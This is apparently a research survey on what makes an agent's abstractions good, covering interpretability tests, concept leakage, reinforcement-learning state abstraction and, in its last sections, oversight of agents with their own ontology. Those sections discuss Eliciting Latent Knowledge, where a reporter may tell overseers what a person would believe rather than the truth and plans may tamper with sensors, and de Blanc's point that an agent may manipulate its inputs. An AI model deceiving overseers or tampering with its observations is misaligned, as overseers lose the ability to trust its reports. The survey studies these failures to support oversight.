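*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar reply. It accepts that a network "implements", in a minimal sense, any algorithm that such a map can match to it, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But a good explanation should also predict what the agent will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general method, we expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. An arbitrary map gives no basis for this kind of prediction.

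The paper cites evidence from Huang and colleagues that variables located with linear maps can help predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks. For example, the original task might be to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

Limiting the test to linear maps makes it harder to pass, but the test can then miss real variables, such as the room in the robot's XOR code. Researchers have found non-linear codes in small trained networks, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known example of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

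### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can make a network appear to use a variable that it ignores. Suppose the parcel robot's network stores the lamp's state as a number q, which is −2 when the lamp is off and 2 when it is on, but never uses q. Another number, p, is −1 without the parcel and 1 with it, and p does affect the robot's action.

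The robot has no parcel in either of two runs. The lamp is off in the base run, where (q, p) = (−2, −1), and on in the source run, where (q, p) = (2, −1). A rotation can create a new coordinate, (q + p)/√2, that mixes q and p. Copying this coordinate from the source run to the base run, while leaving the other rotated coordinate unchanged, gives (q, p) = (0, 1). The robot now acts as if it held the parcel, although it had no parcel in either run. Someone who looked only at the swap might conclude that the robot uses the lamp to determine whether it has the parcel.

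Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that linear maps can create parasite features whenever both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first, relative to their spread. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They found a likely example in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 to the tens column. If the model does the same, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map relied on, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition hardly seemed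 to depend on the supposed carry variable. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

Plotting the results of interventions gives another check. For a variable the model does use, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. For the supposed carry variable, the inputs all lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

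### Do extracted concepts still work on new inputs?

The features that sparse autoencoders find often transfer poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that use these features with ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

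*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. The features' performance varied widely across new datasets, and only a few of the best ones matched a linear probe.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both approaches have trouble with new combinations of familiar factors. In data with 1,000 possible factors, sparse autoencoders' ability to detect a factor in new combinations fell to about chance when many factors were active at once. Methods that computed a separate sparse code for each input declined more gradually and did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. The autoencoders therefore failed to recover some information that was still there.

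These studies test whether someone can still read a concept, not whether the concept drives behaviour. To predict what the parcel robot will do in a new warehouse, an observer needs the signal to still mean "holding" there and to still affect what the robot does. Huang and colleagues' work comes closer to this because it uses causal variables to predict the model's behaviour.

### Named concepts that carry hidden information

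A designer can instead require the agent to make its decisions through named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts a set of concepts from the input, then chooses a label using only those predictions. A person can inspect the concepts and, in principle, correct them. But the predictions may contain more information than the concepts' names suggest, which researchers call leakage.

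Suppose the parcel robot must choose its actions from a single number, its estimated probability of holding the parcel. Training could produce the following code:

| Situation | Reported probability of holding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Store, parcel not held | 10% | grab |
| Dock, parcel not held | 1% | move |
| Store, parcel held | 90% | move |
| Dock, parcel held | 99% | deliver |

All four reports are right about the parcel, and a person would probably read 90% and 99% as much the same. But the robot can tell from the difference which room it is in.

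*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the correct label. If the four situations are equally likely, knowing whether the robot holds the parcel gives 0.5 bits about the best action. The reported probability gives 1.5 bits, so one bit has leaked. An interchange intervention would reveal this. Copying the 99% from the dock into a run in the store would make the robot try to deliver there, when "holding" alone predicts that it should move.

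Rounding the number to yes or no would close this channel, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that yes-or-no concepts can still leak, though less. A robot with a second concept called "lamp" could use it to record the room. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male".

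Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy, and high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if linear boundaries can separate the classes, a large enough set of randomly chosen concept vectors will probably keep them separable. A better check is to predict the label using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the robot's "lamp" concept predicts its actions, it must contain information about something other than the lamp.

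A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than their true values do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show that the concepts explain its decisions.

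*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some designs let information bypass the concepts, and that removing this leakage can greatly reduce performance. Without leakage, the parcel robot cannot do its job if its only concept is whether it holds the parcel. Adding "room" as a second named concept would solve the problem. In a harder task, the designer may not know which concept is missing, or people may not yet have a name for it.

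## Do the criteria agree?

The table below compares four of the parcel robot's abstractions. Two of them, the plain code and the XOR code, separate all eight states and differ only in whether the first bit stores the room or "room XOR lamp". The bit counts assume that all eight states are equally likely.

| Abstraction | Value loss in the delivery task | Planning with its own model works | Bits | Average reward at the dock with the lamp penalty | Separate factors | Lamp recoverable |
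|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states, plain code | 0 | yes | 3 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Lamp ignored | 0 | yes | 2 | 0 | yes, for the two it keeps | no |
| Three best-action groups | 0 | not always | 1.5 | 0 | no | no |
| All eight states, XOR code | 0 | yes | 3 | 0.5 | no | yes |

Value loss is zero in every row, so it doesn't help us choose. The best-action groups use the fewest bits, but they are the only ones with which a planner can go wrong. The plain code matches or beats the XOR code in every column, so we can discard the XOR code without deciding which criteria matter most. Choosing among the other three rows does require that decision. Ignoring the lamp saves a bit but fails the penalty task, and merging by best action saves another half bit but makes planning unreliable.

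A robot can also earn good rewards with a false model. Suppose the robot notes the lamp only when it is at the dock with the parcel, the only situation where the lamp can affect the best action. This gives five groups and 2.25 bits, and the robot loses no reward in either task. But "store, parcel held" now covers both lamp settings, so in the abstract model the lamp has a fresh 50% chance of being off each time the robot returns to the dock. In the penalty task, a robot that finds the lamp on will therefore drive to the store and back forever. It earns 0, which is the most it can earn with the lamp on, so the model's error doesn't lower its reward. The value of holding the parcel in the store is about 0.76 in the model, while the true average is 0.45.

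### Which criteria imply others?

Three of the criteria form a chain in which each implies the next. If merged states share a one-step model, they also share optimal action values. When value iteration starts with all values at zero, merged states have equal values after every pass, and therefore in the limit, because they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group. If merged states share optimal action values, they share a best action, so the abstraction can express an optimal policy and its value loss is zero.

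These implications hold in only one direction. The three best-action groups have no value loss, but states within a group have different action values. In the delivery task, states within each of the five groups just described share optimal action values, but they do not all share a one-step model, because *move* takes the two "store, parcel held" states to different groups.

The five groups also show that adding detail can break a guarantee. They come from splitting one group of the lamp-blind abstraction, whose members do share a one-step model. If the members of each group have equal action values, they still do after any split, but they may no longer have equal probabilities of reaching each group, because the split creates new groups to reach.

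Separation of factors is independent of all tests that depend only on which states an abstraction merges. The plain and XOR codes tie on all of those tests, but only the plain code separates the factors. Conversely, a code with only the lamp bit separates factors perfectly but is useless for delivery. Natural latents and value are also independent. The lamp is a natural latent that the delivery robot can ignore, while "parcel held" matters for delivery even if only one sensor detects it.

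Some conflicts are unavoidable. An abstraction that merges states always fails on some task, as the robot that ignores the lamp does when there is a lamp penalty. Merging also limits how much anyone can recover about the state, since an abstraction cannot provide more bits of information about the state than it carries.

Other conflicts depend on the problem. Using separate bits for the room and the parcel takes no extra space when all states are equally likely, but it does take extra space when the robot acts optimally, because the room and the parcel are then correlated.

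### A coarse abstraction that its own data cannot refute

Agents have to estimate most of these scores from experience, and a reasonable-looking score can then select the wrong abstraction. Kandemir and Çelikok prove this with a four-state problem. From the start state, either action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Action *a* in A and action *b* in B have the same small chance of reaching a goal state, which gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. Every other move leads to A or B at random. The agent must choose between the correct abstraction, which keeps all four states separate, and a coarse one that merges A and B.

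Suppose the agent scores each abstraction by how well it predicts its own next label. The correct abstraction has to predict whether A or B comes next, which is a coin flip, so it loses about one bit at each such step. The coarse abstraction uses one label for both states, and that label is nearly always followed by itself. After a start-up period, the coarse abstraction scores better, and in the proof its lead grows by at least 0.63 bits per episode, whatever the agent does. Scoring reward predictions as well makes no difference, because both abstractions predict rewards perfectly.

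Mistakenly merging A and B roughly halves the agent's reward. In episodes of ten steps, where the right action reaches the goal one time in 32, an agent that can tell A from B earns about 1.05 per episode, while one that merges them earns about 0.54.

The agent cannot find the mistake in its labels. When it acts through the coarse abstraction, it is equally likely to be in A or B, whatever has happened before. Both actions therefore seem to reach the goal one time in 64, and the labels behave exactly like a Markov decision process. However, a check for dependence on history would expose the bad merge in the parcel robot's three groups, because the robot's previous action helps predict where *move* will lead.

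The raw observations do contain the evidence, since *a* sometimes reaches the goal from A but never from B. An agent can use this evidence by scoring both abstractions on how well they predict the next raw state. If it averages their predictions, weighted by each abstraction's probability given the data, its total prediction loss exceeds that of the correct abstraction by at most one bit, however long it runs.

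The agent may still explore badly. In another of Kandemir and Çelikok's examples, one action leads to a single state worth 0.5, and the other leads to one of many interchangeable states worth slightly less. An agent that puts enough weight on learning how often each of these states appears will keep choosing the worse action, even if it already knows the correct abstraction and all the rewards. With 2,002 states, 1,000 episodes and a reward difference of 0.1, it loses on average at least 50 of the 100 in total reward that it could lose.

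Another option is to score an abstraction by the mutual information between its next label and its current label and action. This score doesn't reward labels that are easy to predict only because they hardly vary. Merging groups can never raise it, so the coarse abstraction cannot score higher than the correct one, and no abstraction can score higher than the identity abstraction, which merges nothing. Kandemir and Çelikok know of no guarantee on reward for an agent that selects abstractions this way.

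Scoring by value, as the GOLF algorithm does, avoids these problems. Each candidate must predict the reward plus the best estimated value at the next state. In the four-state problem, the correct abstraction does this better because it can attribute the successes of *a* to state A. GOLF's guarantee holds even if the goal changes before every episode, provided that the agent recalculates the rewards in its old data and each goal depends only on the correct abstraction's states and the action. A lamp penalty would violate the second condition for a robot whose candidates all ignore the lamp.

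### Accurate predictions or fast plans?

*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) compared objectives for choosing a robot's predicates while keeping the rest of the system the same. In bilevel planning, a planner searches for a sequence of abstract steps and then tries to turn it into movements. If that fails, it tries the next abstract plan. The robot starts with only the predicates needed to state its goals, such as "block 1 is on block 2". It adds others one at a time from a list of 200 candidates, always choosing the one that most improves the objective.

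Silver and colleagues' own objective estimates planning time. It runs the abstract search on each training task and estimates the probability that each abstract plan will work as

(1 − ε) ε^|abstract plan length − demonstration length|,

with ε = 0.00001. The demonstrations are close to optimal, so an abstract plan that is much shorter than the demonstration probably skips a necessary step. The objective combines these probabilities with the size of the search and a fixed cost for trying to turn a plan into movements.

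They compared this with three alternatives. The bisimulation objective counts the demonstrated steps that the abstract model predicts wrongly. The branching objective minimises the number of abstract actions that seem possible in each demonstrated state. The Boltzmann objective favours predicates that make the demonstrator's choices look sensible. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the robot solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs of 50 tasks each. These tasks were harder than the training tasks.

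| Environment | Planning time | Bisimulation | Branching | Boltzmann | Hand-written predicates | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks in a line | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 39.6 |
| Building towers | 98.4 | 19.0 | 98.4 | 64.8 | 98.6 | 3.2 |
| Painting | 100.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Using tools | 96.8 | 26.2 | 75.8 | 64.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Silver and colleagues found that the bisimulation objective consistently chose good predicates but too few of them. In the tower task, the goal predicates alone let the planner stack blocks without picking them up. Adding *Holding* fixes this, and the abstract model then makes no more errors on the demonstrations, so the bisimulation objective adds no more predicates. But the planner still produces plans that lift blocks with others on top of them or hold two blocks at once. The planning-time objective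 also adds *NothingAbove* and *HandEmpty*, which rule out both.

The low scores are consistent with the theorem that bisimulation guarantees optimal planning, because the theorem requires the model to be right about every action in every state. The demonstrations contain only actions that worked, so a model can wrongly allow the robot to lift a covered block without making any errors on them. The low scores are therefore evidence against estimating bisimulation from successful demonstrations, not against exact bisimulation.

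The comparison also favours the planning-time objective, because solving tasks within a time limit is close to what it optimises. Learning with this objective also took much longer. In the tower task, it took about 2.8 hours, compared with 13 minutes for bisimulation and 26 minutes for branching, which solved as many tasks there.

Fast planning can also conflict with compactness. In the line task, the robot invented predicates equivalent to the two hand-written ones and then added two more, "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear". Both follow from a goal predicate the robot already had, so a description-length criterion gives a reason to delete them. With them, planning took 0.006 seconds on average instead of 0.045, because the planner no longer moved blocks already in place or left blocks on targets that other blocks needed.

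The best predicates even depend on the planner's heuristic, its rule for estimating how far a state is from the goal. In the tower task, one heuristic led to searches of about 2,900 nodes with either learned or hand-written predicates. With another heuristic, the search took 122 nodes with the learned predicates and 3,883 with the hand-written ones. The two sets distinguish the same situations, since each predicate in one set can be defined from those in the other. On a problem with 36 blocks, the planner found a solution in 12.5 seconds with the learned predicates, but found none in two hours with the standard ones. Silver and colleagues note that this combination of search method and heuristic is unusual and that the results are specific to it.

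*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) first trains neural networks to recognise many candidate predicates, then uses a planning objective to select among them, because not all the learned predicates help with planning.

### Hints that help one solver and hinder another

An abstraction's usefulness can also depend on who uses it. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies abstractions written as short hints for maths problems, such as a useful lemma or a warning about a common mistake. It tests whether a language model solves more problems with the hint than without it.

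In a first experiment, hints from a strong model, o4-mini, helped only if they were long and detailed and the solver was capable enough to follow them. The most compressed abstractions were therefore not the most useful.

Qu and colleagues then trained one model to write hints and another to use them. The table compares three versions of a small solver, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems from two mathematics competitions.

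| Solver | AIME 2025: without → with hints | AMC 2023: without → with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.8% → 36.3% | 86.4% → 78.0% |
| Trained without hints | 37.9% → 34.9% | 86.4% → 82.0% |
| Trained with hints | 38.0% → 42.5% | 87.3% → 88.4% |

Whether hints help a solver depends on its training as well as its ability. On AIME, training without hints raised the solver's score when it worked alone, but giving it hints then lowered its score. The solver trained with hints benefited from them on both sets of problems, probably because it earned rewards in training only when it had a hint.

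However, the hints also helped a solver they were not made for. The trained hint-writer was weaker than o4-mini, yet its hints raised o4-mini's accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%.

Usefulness needs at least one other criterion, because the most useful hint would be one that gives away the answer. When Qu and colleagues built their initial set of hints, they checked that a model given the hint without the problem never produced the right answer in 16 attempts. During later training, another model checked the hints for leaked answers.

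### Different encoders, different structures

In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) extract a state machine from demonstrations of a robot task. An encoder turns camera images into features, which a clustering algorithm turns into symbols. Another algorithm then groups histories that seem to lead to the same future. Each group becomes a node in the machine and represents a phase of the task, such as aligning a peg with a hole. The machine provides a rough action, which a neural network corrects.

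For the task of inserting a peg, three different encoders led to different machines. Pan and colleagues compared them on six measures:

- the success rate;
- the success rate divided by the number of nodes;
- how closely the rough actions match the demonstrations;
- the share of transitions that stay in the same node;
- how different the symbols look from one another;
- how different the actions on different transitions are.

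The most successful machine did not have the highest or lowest score on every measure. For example, its rough actions matched the demonstrations relatively poorly, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the machine had not overfitted. In a separate test, success peaked at an intermediate threshold for treating two histories as the same.

Pan and colleagues conclude that defining a good abstraction is "ill-posed" because the right level of detail depends on the context, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The machine based on an expert policy's encoder succeeded 85.6% of the time, while one based on DINO, a general-purpose vision model, succeeded 63.2% of the time. The second machine may lack some of the task's structure. Different machines with equal success rates would be better evidence that several abstractions can be equally good.

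### Is "good" always relative to a purpose?

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing a criterion with the abstraction it produces. A criterion can be general even if no abstraction is. For example, "merge states that share optimal action values" is the same rule for every task, but it sorts the parcel robot's states into four groups in the delivery task and six in the task with the lamp penalty. When the lamp is on in the second task, every action is worth 0 except delivering at the dock, so the other three situations merge.

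Some abstractions can be compared without specifying a purpose. If we ignore the effort of learning and planning, abstraction X is at least as good as Y for every reward function exactly when X separates every pair of states that Y separates. An agent using such an X can copy any policy available through Y. If X instead merges a pair that Y separates, a task that rewards an action in one of those states and penalises it in the other will favour Y.

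This comparison always puts the identity abstraction, which keeps all eight states separate, at the top. It ranks the lamp-blind abstraction above the three best-action groups, but it cannot rank any two of the 105 ways to split the eight states into pairs. A reason to discard a particular detail has to come from elsewhere, such as knowing which tasks are likely.

Preparing for any goal can also slow learning. Kandemir and Çelikok study problems in which an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data. On their hardest examples with S states, every agent loses about S^(1/4) times as much reward as it would with a fixed goal. The factor is about √S for agents that learn nothing about the world from the goals they receive. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100, ignoring logarithmic terms.

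Even so, an abstraction built for one purpose often works for others. The hints that helped o4-mini came from a model trained to help a much smaller solver. Learning with Silver and colleagues' planning-time objective, which makes no reference to human concepts, produced *Holding* and *HandEmpty*, which engineers also use. The second example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demonstrations came from a planner that used hand-written predicates. A fairer test would be to learn symbols under several objectives, using demonstrations from a system without those predicates, and see which symbols keep appearing.

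## Which criteria matter for overseeing an agent with its own ontology?

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. An agent that discovers its own abstractions also chooses its own ontology, and its overseers have to work with that ontology. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight works and how it might weaken. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's introduction to the report, divides oversight into three jobs: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

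All three jobs depend on which information the agent's abstraction keeps. An overseer needs answers to questions that the agent's task didn't require it to answer, such as whether anyone was nearby when a pallet fell. Goals and limits have to refer to something the agent represents, since an agent can't follow a rule like "stop when a person is present" if it can't tell when someone is there. The overseer also has to notice when the agent's concepts change, because a test or rule written last month may no longer mean what it did.

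### Zero value loss, zero information

Suppose the parcel robot's lamp comes on whenever a person is in the warehouse. The abstraction that ignores the lamp still has zero value loss in the delivery task and supports reliable planning. But if people come and go independently of the robot's work, the abstract state contains no information about whether anyone is there.

The same can happen with any reward. An abstraction φ that passes the bisimulation test, the strictest test of sufficiency described earlier, still passes if we add to the state a variable V that varies independently of everything else and affects neither the rewards nor the other variables. This is because the states that φ merges still share their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each group. But φ(S) contains no information about V, so I(φ(S); V) = 0. Sufficiency for a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an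 abstraction keeps any information about variables the reward ignores. A compression criterion would rank an abstraction that also kept V lower, because it would be larger and earn no more.

An agent's abstractions are more likely to keep facts that affect the task, but the agent needs only the part of each fact that matters for reward. Suppose a person blocks the dock a quarter of the time, a pallet blocks it another quarter, and the robot can clear the way by nudging either of them. The robot needs to know whether the dock is blocked, but not by what, so it has no reason to treat the person differently from the pallet. Whether a person is there has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing whether the dock is blocked provides only 0.31 of them.

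An overseer could bypass the robot's concepts by wiring the lamp directly to the robot's brakes. This is a sensible precaution when a dedicated sensor detects the danger. It doesn't help when the evidence is spread across many readings that only the robot combines, or when the overseer wants to know whether a plan will put someone in danger an hour from now.

### Adding the overseer's questions to the task

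The obvious remedy is to treat the overseer's questions as further tasks. If the questions are functions q₁, …, qₖ of the state, the designer can allow the agent to merge two states only if they have the same answer to every question and match on everything the original task needs.

This guarantees an answer to each listed question and to any combination of them. If we count a question as a choice of which states get a "yes", there are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no questions about the robot's eight states. The lamp-blind abstraction has four groups, which is enough to answer 2⁴ = 16 of them. Adding "is the lamp on?" separates all eight states and makes all 256 answerable. If the overseer asks only whether the lamp is on while the robot is at the dock, the abstraction needs six groups, which is enough to answer 2⁶ = 64 questions. The overseer still can't use it to tell whether a person is present while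 the robot is in the store.

To answer questions about the future, an abstraction has to keep more than the present answer. Whether someone will be at the dock in ten steps, for example, may depend on the time of day and on which doors are open, so the abstraction has to keep those too. A designer can require this by treating each answer as an extra reward and applying the bisimulation test to all the rewards together. Only splitting the existing groups by their present answers may break the abstract model, as in the five-group robot example in the previous section.

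If the questions are independent of each other and of the task, k yes-or-no questions multiply the number of abstract states by up to 2ᵏ. Twenty questions would turn the robot's four groups into about 4.2 million. But the description of each state grows by only 20 bits, so the difficulty depends heavily on how the agent stores the answers. An agent may cope easily if it keeps each answer in its own variable and learns separately how each one changes, but it will not if it learns about every combination from scratch. Separating factors therefore matters much more here than in the delivery task, where it was optional.

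A question about safety is better treated as a fixed requirement than as a term weighed against size, because weighing tends to sacrifice the overseer's questions about rare situations. If a person is present half the time, keeping the lamp takes 1 bit and prevents a wrong answer in half of all cases, so it is worthwhile if the designer counts each error as worse than 2 bits. If a person is present one time in a hundred, keeping the lamp takes only 0.08 bits, but it prevents an error in only one case in a hundred, so each error must count for more than 8 bits.

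Requirements can't cover questions that nobody thought of. Overseers can partly make up for this by keeping the raw sensor records, so that an investigator can ask new questions about a past incident. Those records show what happened around the robot but not what it took into account, and they don't help overseers give it a new rule that uses concepts it lacks.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

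Even a well-chosen set of questions can lose its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear definition.

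A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same, but the agent may then manipulate those inputs instead of changing the world as the designer wants. So de Blanc looks for a way to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. Let U give the utility of each state in O₀. If φ maps each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over the states in O₀, the agent can value a new state by averaging U over that distribution.

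The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what anyone has named their states. The method therefore looks for φ, together with a map ψ in the other direction, such that each model can stand in for the other. For each action x, let Tˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities, and let A be the matrix that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two maps should minimise

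Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. The first term, for instance, is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but the accompanying text supports the version above.)

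In a small test, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search, the utilities that map gives for the original goal, and the utilities it would give if the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell.

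| New cell | Old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly because the agent can see the end of the corridor in both models. The other goal becomes blurred, and neither model determines whether the middle cell should count.

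A limit can fail more badly if the new model drops the variable it refers to. Suppose the overseer wrote a rule in the eight-state model that gives each *move* with the lamp on a penalty of 1. From the store without the parcel, a delivery is worth 0.81 and requires one *move* a step later, when the penalty is discounted to 0.9. With the lamp on, the total is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the robot stays put. The robot then switches to the lamp-blind model. The natural map sends each new state to its lamp-on and lamp-off versions with probability ½ each, so every *move* now has an expected penalty of 0.5. A delivery is worth 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36, and the robot drives whether or not anyone is there. Raising the penalty to 2 makes the total negative, so the robot never delivers. The translation is as faithful as the new model permits, but the rule can no longer make the robot's behaviour depend on the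 lamp.

de Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc beginning. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same. A programmer could specify the goal in one model and translate it into many others before switching the agent on, but only if the agent's eventual model is among them. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* adds that overseers might detect a change of ontology and fix its effects safely, or might not detect it until something goes wrong.

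### Does the agent say what it knows?

An overseer could try to get answers out of the agent's model instead of translating goals into it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. A trained model predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine.

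The predictor has presumably worked out that someone will tamper with the camera, or it could not have predicted the footage so well. The overseer therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. The training data come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters do equally well on such data:

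- The direct translator works out which parts of the predictor's model correspond to the diamond and reports what they imply.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that.

The translator and the simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If the people labelling the data make any mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

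Christiano and colleagues try three ways of producing better data, each of which removes one bad reporter and leaves room for another.

First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the data truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only a few of the others will see nothing wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred will match every label but still miss an attack that exploits physics no person understands.

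AI assistants could instead teach people more science before they label the data. This might take far more computation than training the predictor did, just as explaining why a protein folds in a certain way may be harder than predicting that it will. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might have no variable for the diamond, or it might keep the variable but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

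Choosing the simplest reporter does not reliably select a translator either, because a translator has to handle the predictor's whole model. If that model is complicated enough, simulating a person is simpler.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one suited to human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, before anyone can develop another. They think an AI is unlikely to differ from people mainly in how it models basic physics. They worry more about messy differences that nobody could describe as higher or lower levels of abstraction. ARC, the research centre that published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. When the AI reasons with an explicit probabilistic model, this problem is called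 ontology identification.

The approach also assumes that the diamond is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that this is necessary because otherwise there might be no natural difference between translating and simulating. Even if the assumption holds, translation may not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases in which a direct translator would say that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is, even though the plan contains enough information to work out its position. The argument about the lamp suggests one way this could happen. Once a plan has replaced the camera's feed with a recording, the later footage doesn't depend on the diamond, so a model trained only to predict footage has no reason to keep track of it.

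### What natural latents and condensation would add

If a safety-relevant fact is a natural latent over two observations, then any model that predicts both observations and fully explains their correlation must determine that fact, so the direct translator must exist. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot trained only to deliver parcels, because the robot predicts neither light reading. But a designer could make it apply by training the robot to predict the readings of two separate sensors that each reveal whether a person is present.

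Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that natural latents could protect concepts against changes of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects them, the old theory's natural latents over those parts carry over to the new one. Their standard example is temperature, which is also the goal in de Blanc's thought experiment. A definition of temperature in terms of moving atoms may not survive the change to quantum physics. But temperature is a natural latent over separate chunks of a gas, so any new model that predicts the chunks and explains what connects them will contain it in some form. An overseer who wants a limit to still apply after the agent's model changes should therefore define it by several independent traces in the world, not by a variable inside the model.

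Another of their examples is a process in which one part of the state almost never changes while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. If the robot delivers parcels all day and the lamp doesn't change, the robot's morning and afternoon states share only the state of the lamp, which is therefore a natural latent over the two. Latents of this kind would suit limits based on lasting facts, such as which areas the robot may not enter, better than limits that refer to people who come and go.

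Tampering weakens the guarantee. If a plan can fake the camera image, the image no longer determines whether the diamond is there, so the diamond is not fully redundant. If tampering is rare, the average error stays small and the theorem holds approximately, but the error is concentrated in the cases with tampering.

Condensation suits an overseer with many questions, because it must allow every original observation to be reconstructed exactly. An agent that condensed all its sensor readings could not discard the information about the lamp. *condensation and relevance* likens the result to a data structure that serves a given set of queries, and the overseer could include the safety questions in that set. If the agent's condensation and the overseer's were both close to perfect, each side could recover the other's shared concepts by the agreement theorem, though sometimes only as a group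 of latents.

This requires data in which a few observations are enough to estimate each shared latent. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives the example of points that fall into four clusters, where a single point roughly locates the centre of its cluster. Camera images may not meet this requirement. *Research directions in condensation* mentions reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene do not allow even an almost perfect condensation of the kinds defined so far.

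### Ranking the criteria for oversight

The first criterion is whether the abstraction covers the safety-relevant variables. If it merges "person present" with "nobody there", an agent relying on it can't answer questions about people or follow rules about them, and no later analysis of the abstract state can recover the difference. Coverage alone isn't enough, because the identity abstraction covers everything and so does stored camera footage, but the other criteria don't matter without it.

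The next criterion is truth under intervention. An overseer who writes a limit in terms of "person present" has to know that this signal controls whether the robot moves. Swapping the signal's value between two runs tests this, as long as the overseer doesn't interpret the network so flexibly that any description would pass. But a signal can be true without controlling anything. A robot might track the lamp and report it correctly but ignore it in every decision, and the signal would then fail a swap test on the robot's actions. For questions of fact, it is better to intervene on the world by switching the lamp and see whether the report changes to match. An overseer who needs both answers and limits has to run both tests.

 

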